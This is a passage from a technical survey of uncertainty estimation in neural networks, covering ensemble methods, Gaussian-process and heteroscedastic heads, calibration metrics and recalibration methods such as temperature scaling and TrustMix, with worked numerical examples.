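where ∘ means multiplying element by element. All members share the matrix W_0. The vectors r_i and s_i belong to member i alone, and their product r_i s_iᵀ is a matrix of rank 1, in which the entry in row a and column b is simply r_i[a] × s_i[b]. Each member thus rescales the rows and columns of a common matrix.

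The feedforward layers in Plex's largest vision model are 1,024 by 4,096, so the savings for three members are easy to work out:

- The shared matrix has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights.
- Each member adds 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 numbers, which makes 15,360 for three.
- The total is 4,209,664, or 0.37% more than a single layer.
- Three full copies would need 12,582,912 weights.

The computer never has to build the matrix W_i, because W_i x = r_i ∘ (W_0 (s_i ∘ x)). It scales the input by s_i, multiplies by the shared matrix and scales the output by r_i. This saves memory, but each member still needs its own multiplication by W_0. Plex limits the extra computation by applying BatchEnsemble only in the last two blocks. In a network of 24 blocks with three members, the first 22 blocks run once and the last two run three times, for a total of 28 block computations, compared with 24 for a single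 model and 72 for a deep ensemble of three.

The drawback is that the members can't differ freely. They all depend on W_0, so an error from the shared matrix is likely to appear in every member.

### A Gaussian-process last layer

The other two extensions in Plex replace the head. One is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and a variance for each input. The variance is small near the training data and larger elsewhere. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for large datasets, so Plex uses an approximation from SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process).

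The layer first turns the backbone's features h(x) into a new set of features, φ(x) = cos(W h(x) + b). The weights W and b are random numbers that stay fixed throughout training. For each class, the layer then calculates a logit and a variance:

logit(x) = φ(x)ᵀ β

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x)

Training fits only β in this head. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is the sum of φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ over all training examples, so it records which directions in the feature space the training data cover.

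Suppose, for example, that 99 training examples all have the same φ, of length 1. A test input with that φ has a variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. A test input whose φ also has length 1 but is at right angles to theirs has a variance of 1. To get probabilities, the model treats the logit as a Gaussian with this variance and averages the softmax over its possible values. A larger variance moves the average toward an even split among the classes.

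The cosine also helps by capping the logits, since it always lies between −1 and 1. With an ordinary linear head, features further out in the "dog" direction produce ever larger logits, so an extreme input can get extreme confidence.

This layer measures distance between features, so it can't help when the backbone gives a coyote features close to those of dogs. The full SNGP method also constrains the network's hidden weights to try to prevent such overlaps. Tran and colleagues left out this constraint, arguing that a large pretrained backbone already gives inputs with different meanings different features. The layer's success therefore depends on the pretraining.

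### A heteroscedastic last layer

The heteroscedastic head deals with label uncertainty, which varies from one input to another. It places a Gaussian over the whole vector of logits and predicts both its mean and its spread from the input:

u ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), p(y|x) = E[softmax(u/τ)]

E is the average over draws of u, and τ is a setting that engineers tune. In the earlier example, logits of 4 for dog and 1 for cat gave "dog" a probability of 0.95. If the difference between the two logits has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, the averaged probability falls to about 0.75. The head can learn a large spread for ambiguous pictures and a small one for clear pictures. The covariance matrix Σ(x) also lets it learn which labels tend to compete, such as "desk" and "monitor" for a photograph that shows both.

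With 1,000 classes, a full covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries for every input. The method therefore uses a low-rank approximation, and another efficiency technique, borrowed from BatchEnsemble, extends it to tens of thousands of classes.

Both heads put a Gaussian over the logits, but their variances have different sources. The Gaussian-process variance shrinks with more training examples near the input. The heteroscedastic variance should remain, because it comes from disagreement over labels, such as what to call a picture of a cluttered desk, which more examples will not resolve. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

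### What the two Plex models contain

ViT-Plex, the image model, adds BatchEnsemble and the heteroscedastic head to the existing Vision Transformer. T5-Plex, the text model, adds BatchEnsemble and the Gaussian-process head to the existing T5 transformer. Tran and colleagues chose these pairs because they had the best average rank among the variants they tried for images and for text.

| Model | Small | Base | Large | Pretraining data |
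|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Plex | 22 million weights | 87 million | 325 million | ImageNet-21K, or JFT with up to 4 billion images |
| T5-Plex | 77 million weights | 250 million | 880 million | C4, hundreds of gigabytes of English text from the web |

The team released the checkpoints it had trained on public data. Outsiders can rerun the tests on T5-Plex and the ImageNet-21K version of ViT-Plex, but not on the JFT versions, which produced most of the best image results.

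### Which parts need to be present in pretraining

Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so it matters whether an extension works when engineers add it after pretraining. Tran and colleagues tested this by loading an ordinary pretrained model into each extended architecture. They copied every weight the two models shared and initialized the rest from scratch. A BatchEnsemble built this way inherits the shared matrix W_0, but its vectors r_i and s_i start with random values. The head was new in every case, as it always is when the classes change.

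On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble and deep ensembles did better on all three metrics when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than when added only in fine-tuning. The two heads worked about equally well either way.

Pretraining with a heteroscedastic head had improved performance on JFT itself, but to the team's surprise, models pretrained with an ordinary head did as well or better after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that engineers discard the pretraining head, so any lasting benefit would have to come through the backbone's features, and an ordinary head seems to produce features that are just as good. BatchEnsemble's vectors are inside the backbone, so they carry over and have all of pretraining to become different from one another.

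Someone who downloads an ordinary checkpoint can therefore add either head without losing much, but would have to repeat the pretraining to get the full benefit of BatchEnsemble. Pretraining with BatchEnsemble also changes the model under test, so comparing ViT-Plex with its unextended baseline means comparing two different pretrained models. A comparison that changes only the head shows the effect of the head alone.

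To save compute, T5-Plex starts from the official T5 checkpoints and adds both extensions only during fine-tuning, contrary to the lesson from images. Its scores may therefore understate what BatchEnsemble could do for text, but this is a guess because the ablation covered only images.

### Ensembles that share a checkpoint

The most direct challenge to ensembles of pretrained models comes from Xiao and colleagues, who compared 120 ways of building a text classifier. They used five families of language models (BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), with 109 to 350 million weights, and varied the model size, the loss function and the method for estimating uncertainty. The tasks were to judge sentiment, decide whether one sentence follows from another and choose a sensible continuation of a sentence. Each task had a second test set from another source, such as restaurant reviews for a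 model trained on film reviews.

The team measured how much each uncertainty method reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, reduced it the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes and then an ensemble of five models. A last layer with a learned probability distribution over its weights, trained by variational inference, increased calibration error. The ensemble made predictions more accurate but improved calibration less than earlier research had suggested.

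This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, whose ensembles held up better than temperature scaling on distorted images. But the two groups asked somewhat different questions. Temperature scaling can improve on an uncorrected model and still get worse as the shift grows, and Xiao and colleagues did not vary the degree of shift. They also suggest that the ensemble did poorly because all five members started from the same pretrained checkpoint, which made their errors strongly correlated, a problem that networks trained from scratch don't have.

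Tran and colleagues' data support the explanation. In an appendix, they compare two kinds of ensemble with four members, using average scores from 0 to 100 over their image tasks:

| Model | Prediction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 91.13 | 92.71 |
| Four fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model | 91.41 | 92.83 |
| Four models pretrained and fine-tuned separately | 91.99 | 93.44 |

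Separate pretraining raised the gain in prediction from 0.28 to 0.86 points and the gain in uncertainty from 0.12 to 0.73. These figures have no error bars, and averaging over many metrics can hide large differences between them, but the pattern is what correlated ensemble members would produce.

The text results agree in part. Tran and colleagues write that their deep ensemble does well on MNLI, but with the base-sized T5 it scored 0.938 for in-distribution generalization on that dataset, the same as the unextended baseline. BatchEnsemble, also added only in fine-tuning, reached 0.949. The ensemble became competitive once its members had Gaussian-process heads (0.950), but Tran and colleagues say that this combination needs ten times the memory and compute.

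Some ensemble methods may still help when all members start from one checkpoint, but sharing a checkpoint removes the main reason for training a deep ensemble. A suite that reports a deep ensemble should state whether its members were pretrained separately, because an ensemble built from one checkpoint can differ less from a single model than from an ensemble with separately pretrained members.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using ELECTRA, choosing the larger version of a model, applying temperature scaling and fine-tuning with focal loss. The ELECTRA recommendation is out of date, but temperature scaling is still useful as a control because it takes almost no computation and never changes which answer the model chooses.

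### Ensembles made by pruning

In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) make the members of an ensemble by removing parts of one pretrained model. In a transformer, attention layers control how much each token, such as a word or an image patch, draws on the others. Each layer has several attention heads, unrelated to the classification head, that do this in parallel.

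The Hydra Ensembles method starts with three copies of the model and removes a different selection of attention heads from each. On ImageNet, the copies kept an average of 8 of the 12 heads in each layer. The method then fine-tunes each copy on its own and merges them into one network, which keeps the copies' attention heads separate but averages the weights of their feedforward layers.

There are two ways to choose the heads. Taylor pruning estimates how much the loss would rise without each head and removes the least important ones. The circuit version uses validation data designed to test uncertainty and keeps the heads that matter most for it. The results below are for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. The last column gives the average AUROC for detecting unknown classes.

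| Method | Accuracy | Unknown-class AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.67% | 84.40% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.30% | 83.70% |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.53% | 84.34% |
| LoRA ensemble | 80.68% | 84.24% |
| Hydra, Taylor pruning | 81.20% | 85.36% |
| Hydra, circuits | 80.88% | 86.29% |
| Deep ensemble, separately pretrained | 82.19% | 85.48% |

Hydra recovers part of the deep ensemble's advantage in accuracy, and the circuit version outperforms the deep ensemble on detection. The detection comparison isn't quite fair, because the circuit version used validation data about uncertainty that the deep ensemble did not. Taylor pruning needs no such data and roughly matches the deep ensemble on detection. BatchEnsemble did no better than the single model here, although it gave consistent gains in Plex.

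Gabetni and colleagues report that Hydra, timed with 16-bit numbers, takes only 1.07 times as long to run as a single model, while a deep ensemble takes almost three times as long. According to the paper's equations, the tokens of all three members still pass through the averaged feedforward layers, so Hydra should need much more arithmetic than a single model. Its relative running time may therefore differ on other hardware and is worth measuring again there.

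Careless pruning can make a model less accurate and less well calibrated. Removing 2 of 12 attention heads per layer from an OpenCLIP model by Taylor pruning, without fine-tuning afterwards, lowered average accuracy over nine image datasets from 73.65% to 60.75% and raised ECE from 8.68% to 13.76%. A three-member Hydra ensemble with heads chosen by the circuit method, also without fine-tuning, reached 74.00% accuracy and an ECE of 3.49%. Temperature scaling alone lowered the single model's ECE to 4.03%, achieving most of the calibration improvement with much less work.

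The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect trouble on noisy data. Suppose that pruning changes the weights by a small amount δ. The gap between the loss on noisy data and the loss on clean data then changes by about

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(H_noisy − H_clean)δ

where g is the gradient of the noisy loss and each H is a matrix describing how sharply a loss curves. Gabetni and colleagues assume that the first term is not negative and that the noisy loss curves more sharply in every direction. Under those assumptions the gap can only grow. The conclusion follows almost immediately from them, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence that they hold for a given model.

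### Low-rank adapters

A LoRA ensemble trains several sets of the small matrices A and B on one frozen backbone and averages their predictions. In the table above, its results are indistinguishable from those of a single model. When the same study tested it on sentiment classification with BERT, accuracy rose from 92.55% to 92.89% and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 70.2% to 70.8%. An ensemble of three classifiers built on one pretrained BERT reached 93.0% and 74.8%. Small additions to a shared backbone apparently do not make the ensemble members disagree enough.

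Bayesian low-rank adapters learn a probability distribution over the adapter's weights, instead of a few separate adapters, and average the predictions over draws from it. The weak results for LoRA ensembles are a reason for caution about Bayesian adapters, but these could still do better if draws from the learned distribution differ from one another more than separately trained adapters do. A builder who includes Bayesian adapters should compare them with a LoRA ensemble that needs the same number of passes, and with a single adapter after temperature scaling.

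### Uncertainty-aware attention

Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, try to improve a fine-tuned model without any further training. Their method runs the model ten times with dropout switched on and measures how much each token's initial representation varies between runs. It then changes the attention scores inside the model. If a_ij is the score that determines how much token i draws on token j, the new score is

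a_ij × exp(−λ u_ij)

where u_ij is a measure of token uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the effect.

The stated aim is to reduce the influence of unstable tokens. But in the default version, u_ij depends only on token i, so all of that token's scores shrink by the same factor. This makes an unstable token spread its attention more evenly, but does not directly reduce how much other tokens attend to it. Making u_ij depend on token j comes closer to the aim, but it sharply lowered accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, a test of whether a passage answers a question.

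The table gives the ECE of BERT classifiers, averaged over SQuAD 2.0, MNLI and the sentiment dataset SST-2.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 10.7% |
| UAT-LITE | 9.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 8.9% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 8.9% |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 3.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.7% |
| SNGP | 1.0% |

The drop in error from 10.7% to 9.6% is a relative reduction of about 10%, although the abstract reports an average of about 20%. On SST-2, the error rose from 5.3% to 6.1%. UAT-LITE also took 22.7 times as long as ordinary inference (1,427 milliseconds per batch instead of 63), whereas temperature scaling added less than one millisecond. These results don't justify using UAT-LITE for calibration alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining it with temperature scaling rather than replacing temperature scaling, mainly for deciding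 when a model should abstain, and only where speed is unimportant.

SNGP's result needs checking before it can be taken as strong support for Gaussian-process heads. The results table lists calibration error on these three datasets but not accuracy, and even a constant answer can be well calibrated, as in the WikipediaTalk example. Hossain and colleagues also warn that SNGP's calibration can depend on implementation details. Their other last-layer method, variational inference, had an average error of 11.7%, worse than plain BERT, which agrees with what Xiao and colleagues found four years earlier.

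### Software

Builders no longer have to write most of these methods from scratch. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks. The library includes deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling, along with 26 metrics and 27 datasets, including NINCO and several altered versions of ImageNet. Users can combine methods, for example by building an ensemble of models that each use Monte Carlo dropout.

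The library alone would not reproduce Plex. Lafage and colleagues left out Gaussian processes because they are hard to scale to large models, so SNGP is missing, though another PyTorch library, Lightning-UQ-Box, has it. The included datasets consist of images and tables of numbers, so a text suite needs its own data. According to Lafage and colleagues, *Uncertainty Baselines*, the library behind Plex, uses the older TensorFlow framework and supports fewer methods.

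A network can reach its best accuracy and its best calibration at different points in training, so the Torch-Uncertainty library can save a separate checkpoint for each metric. Reporting every metric from its own best checkpoint would break the rule of using one model for all the tests. The library also lets users save the checkpoint that does best on a chosen combination of metrics. A suite should fix that combination before training starts, apply it to validation data only, and run every test on the one checkpoint it selects.

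## Measuring calibration and the quality of probabilities

Once the builder has fixed the checkpoint, the suite needs to measure how good the model's probabilities are. Each of the four common measures can give a good score to probabilities that would mislead a user, so a suite needs more than one.

### Four measures on 200 predictions

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

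ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a two-class model makes 200 predictions at only three levels of confidence:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.07. Because the formula takes absolute values, it does not show that the model is overconfident in two bins and underconfident in the other. Average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.77, so the signed gap shows that the model is overconfident by four percentage points overall.

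ECE also uses only the probability of the chosen class. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, call this top-label calibration. They treat it as a practical substitute for a stricter criterion, which requires the predicted probability of every class to match how often that class occurs.

Calibration AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

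calibration AUROC = P(c_correct > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_correct = c_wrong)

Pairing each of the example's 154 correct predictions with each of its 46 wrong ones gives 7,084 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 5,322 of them, counting each tie as half, so the score is 0.75. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, so squeezing them all into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 without reordering them would leave it unchanged.

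Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, depends on the probability that the model gave to the true class y_i:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i(y_i)

The average log loss in the example is 0.47. The ten wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 are 5% of the predictions but contribute 32% of the loss. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single prediction that gives the true class a probability near zero can dominate the average. It does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

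The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the classes:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

Here y_ik is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 to 2, so one very bad prediction has a limited effect. In the example it is 0.295, of which 0.013 comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy and 0.282 from the mixture of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by better separating right answers from wrong ones, even while its calibration gets worse. The same is true of log loss.

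Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For example, if raters would call 70% of a certain kind of picture "dog", the model does best by giving "dog" a probability of 0.7. ECE lacks this property, as toxicity data show.

### A useless model with no calibration error

If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a model that gives every comment a 10% chance of being toxic has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because its confidence and its accuracy are both 90%. But a moderator could not use the model to decide which comments to read first, because it gives them all the same score.

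A second model gives 120 comments a 65% chance of being toxic, and 78 of them are. It gives the other 880 a 2.5% chance, and 22 of them are toxic. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but it separates most of the toxic comments from the rest.

| Measure | Same answer for every comment | Sorts the comments |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0% | 0% |
| Calibration AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Log loss | 0.33 | 0.18 |
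| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Tran and colleagues left the toxicity datasets out of Plex's ECE averages because the data are so unbalanced that a model that always predicts the majority label will get high accuracy and a low ECE. They kept the datasets in their calibration AUROC results.

The problem also occurs with balanced data, but unbalanced data make it harder to notice. On a test set split evenly between two classes, a model that always reports 50% has an ECE of zero, although its 50% accuracy would make the problem obvious.

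### Bins and sample size

The 7% in the first example depends on the choice of bins. If the evaluator puts all confidences above 0.7 in one bin, that bin has an average confidence of 0.875 and an accuracy of 0.8625. The underconfidence at 0.75 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.95, and the ECE drops to 4%. Merging bins cannot raise ECE, so wide bins tend to hide calibration errors.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each contains few predictions, so its measured accuracy varies by chance. If a bin holds n_b predictions and its true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n_b), and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. ECE counts this error as miscalibration. The table shows the approximate ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.8, with the same number of predictions in each bin.

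| Test examples | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The chance component is smaller for models that are usually close to certain, since a(1 − a) is then small. Still, chance accounts for much more of a 4% ECE on a few hundred medical scans than on ImageNet, so evaluators should not compare ECE between test sets of different sizes without a correction.

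One correction subtracts the estimated effect of sampling noise from each bin's squared gap. Sampling adds a(1 − a)/n_b to the squared gap on average, which the evaluator can estimate as acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1). In the first example, the middle bin has a squared gap of 0.0025 and an estimated noise component of 0.0027, so its apparent underconfidence may be entirely sampling noise. The correction lowers the root-mean-square calibration error over all three bins from 8.1% to 6.3%.

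Smooth estimators avoid bin edges altogether. At each confidence c, they take a weighted average of the errors of nearby predictions:

r(c) = Σ_i K(c − c_i)(a_i − c_i) / Σ_i K(c − c_i)

Here a_i is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight K shrinks with distance. The average of |r| over the test set replaces ECE. Moving a prediction from 0.799 to 0.801 can no longer change the result, but someone still has to choose how quickly K shrinks. As with bins, averaging over too wide a range hides real errors, and averaging over too narrow a range picks up noise.

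Evaluators can check any of these estimates with a simulation. For each test prediction, the evaluator draws a simulated outcome that is correct with probability equal to the model's confidence, then calculates the calibration error on the simulated outcomes. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of errors that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get by chance. An observed error within that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

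Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins for their main results. They found the same patterns with 25 and 50 bins, and when they measured the largest or the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. But their paper describes the bins inconsistently, as "equal-mass" (each with the same number of predictions) in one place and equally spaced in another. A suite should fix the type and number of bins before anyone sees the results, and publish each prediction's confidence and correctness so that others can recalculate the error.

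### Calibration in Plex

Tran and colleagues averaged the ECE of their image models over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and separately over six shifted sets. On the three ordinary test sets, ECE was generally below 2.5%, and the Plex extensions roughly halved it. On the shifted sets, the extensions lowered ECE by about 3 percentage points, whether the pretraining data were JFT or ImageNet-21K. Most of the practical benefit was therefore under shift, since halving an error of 2% lowers it by only one point. Larger models and models pretrained on JFT were better calibrated.

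Two of the six shifted sets, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet ReaL-H, contain the ordinary test pictures with new labels, so the average over all six probably understates the error on pictures that have changed.

For text, the extensions lowered ECE by about 3 points on both ordinary and shifted data. The choice of method mattered more than size, since the base-sized T5-Plex was on average better calibrated than the large model without extensions, which has more than three times as many weights. But Tran and colleagues didn't include temperature scaling in their comparison, and it reduced ECE more than ensembles did in the study by Xiao and colleagues. Plex's results therefore don't show whether the extensions calibrate a model better than temperature scaling, which needs much less compute.

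Calibration AUROC also tended to rise with size, but less consistently. The largest Plex model was best on only four of six datasets. The table gives four of the six:

| Dataset | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet | 86.7% | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| MNLI | 76.4% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| Toxic comments | 90.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

The drop on CIFAR-10 doesn't necessarily mean that the large model has worse probabilities. A model with more than 99% accuracy makes fewer than 100 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, so a few confident mistakes can noticeably change the score. A more accurate model may also avoid the easy mistakes that smaller models make with low confidence, so that its remaining mistakes are on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Calibration AUROC is therefore hard to compare between models with different accuracy.

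The ranking of models on RETINA's eye scans depends on the measure. On the ordinary test scans, an ensemble of older networks trained from scratch had an accuracy of 91.6% and a log loss of 0.25. The large Plex model pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an accuracy of 89.8% and a log loss of 0.28, but the best ECE. Plex's confidence was closer to its accuracy, while the ensemble gave higher probabilities to the true answers overall. A clinic that used these probabilities to decide which patients to refer would probably care more about log loss than ECE.

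### Agreement with human raters

ECE and the two scoring rules usually use one true label per picture. To evaluate label uncertainty, the suite uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q) between the distribution of raters' votes, p, and the model's probabilities, q.

Suppose that 40 of 50 raters call a blurry picture a cat and 10 call it a dog, so p is 0.8 and 0.2. Three models all answer "cat":

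| Cat | Dog | Divergence from the raters | Log loss if the only label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The models have the same accuracy. With a single label, the most confident model gets the best log loss on this picture, even though its probabilities are furthest from the raters' votes. Averaged over all 50 votes, log loss would equal the divergence plus the entropy of the votes, −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, which is 0.50 here. No model can reduce this entropy, because it comes from the raters' disagreement. Subtracting it leaves the divergence, which is zero for a model that matches the votes exactly.

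The votes are only a sample of what people would say, so even a model that predicts the true split exactly gets an average divergence of about 1/(2n) with two classes and n raters. That is 0.01 for 50 raters. For five raters it is about 0.1, which is larger than the underconfident model's score in the table. A suite with few votes per picture needs to account for this sampling error before it ranks models with similar scores.

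Tran and colleagues report that models with the heteroscedastic head, which learns a separate spread of logits for each input, matched the raters better than the unextended baseline. On ImageNet ReaL-H, only a deep ensemble, which takes more compute, did better than Plex. On CIFAR-10H, they write that Plex "performs worse" but don't say what it is compared with.

Two differences between the datasets could explain this. ReaL-H rewards high confidence on the pictures that raters never received, while every picture in CIFAR-10H has real votes. The heteroscedastic head also has to learn about disagreement from training data with one label per picture, and CIFAR-10's clean set of ten classes may offer few inconsistent labels to learn from, while ImageNet has many overlapping classes. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but CIFAR-10H is the more trustworthy measure of human disagreement,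 so Plex's advantage on ReaL-H is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Underconfident models and temperature scaling

For years, the usual finding was that neural networks are overconfident and become more so when the data change. Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern in three networks that they call current-generation: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, all pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22K collection. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, these were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. (The designs date from 2022 and 2023, so "current" is relative.)

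Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number T, can correct this kind of error:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Engineers choose the temperature T by minimizing log loss on held-out data. Raising T above 1 lowers confidence, which helps if the model is overconfident, while an underconfident model needs a value below 1. With logits of 4 for dog and 1 for cat, the confidence in dog is 0.95 at T = 1, 0.82 at T = 2 and 0.998 at T = 0.5. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, tuning T reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from old to new probabilities, and a version with smooth splines are more flexible and did even better.

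The team then tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 kinds of damage at five levels) and on two sets of new photographs. The older networks' ECE rose with the severity of the damage, as earlier studies would predict, but the newer networks' ECE fell, even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the newer networks' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

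This improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling. Suppose a model is 86% accurate on ordinary pictures, with an average confidence of 77%. On damaged pictures, its accuracy falls to 68% but its confidence only to 66%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two because the model was already underconfident and its accuracy fell further than its confidence. If engineers sharpened the model until its confidence on ordinary pictures was also 86%, its confidence on damaged ones might be 76%, eight points too high.

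Hekler and colleagues found this effect. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of damage and 3.4 points at the fifth, compared with no correction. Every other method they tried also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels, and even on ImageNetV2. Recalibration still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2 but not on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. It helped the older Vision Transformer and ResNet on both sets.

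If a model is underconfident on ordinary data, a drop in accuracy under shift can bring its accuracy closer to its confidence and so lower its expected calibration error (ECE). A suite that reported only ECE under shift would then rank the model highly without showing why. Reporting the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data would reveal the reason, and it takes no extra computation.

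The pattern also did not hold for medical images. The team fine-tuned four of the networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. When the team corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues conclude that robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from the architecture. They did not isolate the effects of possible causes such as data augmentation and regularization. The breast ultrasound result also needs caution because the test set is only part of a 780-image dataset.

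### Recalibration that depends on the input

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to an ordinary photograph and to a badly damaged one. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, make the correction depend on how unusual the input is. Their method leaves the pretrained model unchanged and works in four steps:

1. Measure how far the input's features are from the average training features, allowing for how much the training features vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance).
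2. Turn this distance D into a weight w = sigmoid(−g(D)), where g is a small network that can only rise as D rises. The weight approaches zero for very distant inputs.
3. Mix the model's logits, after fitting their scale and offset, with a fallback in the proportions w and 1 − w. By default, the fallback is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the model's logits on its training data.
4. Shrink each mixed logit according to its variance and apply the softmax.

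If the two logits are 4 and 1, the fallback's average is 0 for both classes, and w is 0.5, then the mixed logits are 2 and 0.5. Mixing alone lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.82, and the variance lowers it further.

Engineers fit all the parameters by minimizing log loss on held-out in-distribution data, with no shifted examples. This can work because some in-distribution images are also far from the average, and the model usually does worse on them. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant held-out examples before fitting, performance under shift typically suffered much more than when they removed the same number at random.

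The table gives their results for a Vision Transformer on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on pictures with the most severe level of damage.

| Method | ECE, ordinary | ECE, damaged | Log loss, ordinary | Log loss, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.8% | 2.8% | 0.84 | 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.4% | 10.1% | 0.79 | 3.27 |
| Density-aware calibration | 3.7% | 7.4% | 0.79 | 3.24 |
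| Isotonic regression | 2.2% | 11.3% | 1.06 | 9.60 |
| Order-preserving network | 1.4% | 3.9% | 0.73 | 3.31 |
| TrustMix | 1.8% | 2.1% | 0.74 | 3.28 |

TrustMix corrects calibration on ordinary pictures without worsening it on damaged ones, where it is statistically tied with making no correction. Temperature scaling worsens calibration on damaged pictures. Density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature in regions with little training data, prevents only part of that harm.

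Log loss and ECE lead to different conclusions. Temperature scaling more than triples the ECE on damaged pictures but changes log loss by only 0.02, so someone who relied on log loss would hardly notice. Isotonic regression has a good ECE on ordinary pictures but the worst log loss in every setting. It fits a step function for each class, which probably pushes the probability of some true classes close to zero.

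Ziomek and colleagues' uncorrected model has a lower ECE on damaged images than on ordinary ones, like the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested. Yet it is a ViT-B/16, the same architecture as Hekler and colleagues' older Vision Transformer, whose ECE rose with damage. That older model was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while Ziomek and colleagues' model was trained on ImageNet alone. The comparison supports the view that the training recipe determines which way a model errs. It also means that builders need to test each checkpoint, because they can't infer the direction of the error from the architecture.

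Calibration was much worse on CIFAR-100. With an older type of network trained from scratch, ECE under the most severe damage was 28.8% without correction, 22.5% with temperature scaling and 19.2% with TrustMix. The last two are statistically tied, and both are far too high for a user to rely on the probabilities as given. Temperature scaling helped here because the network was overconfident both before and after the shift.

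TrustMix also depends on its distance measure. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a score based on the logits made little difference for the Vision Transformer, but it raised ECE on damaged images from 6.9% to 10.3% for a ResNet. The guarantee that trust falls with distance does not help if a misleading input lies close to the training data, as a coyote may for a model trained on dogs. The classification experiments used three runs per method and only artificial damage, so TrustMix still needs tests on natural changes such as RETINA's country split.

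### Classifiers with tuned prompts

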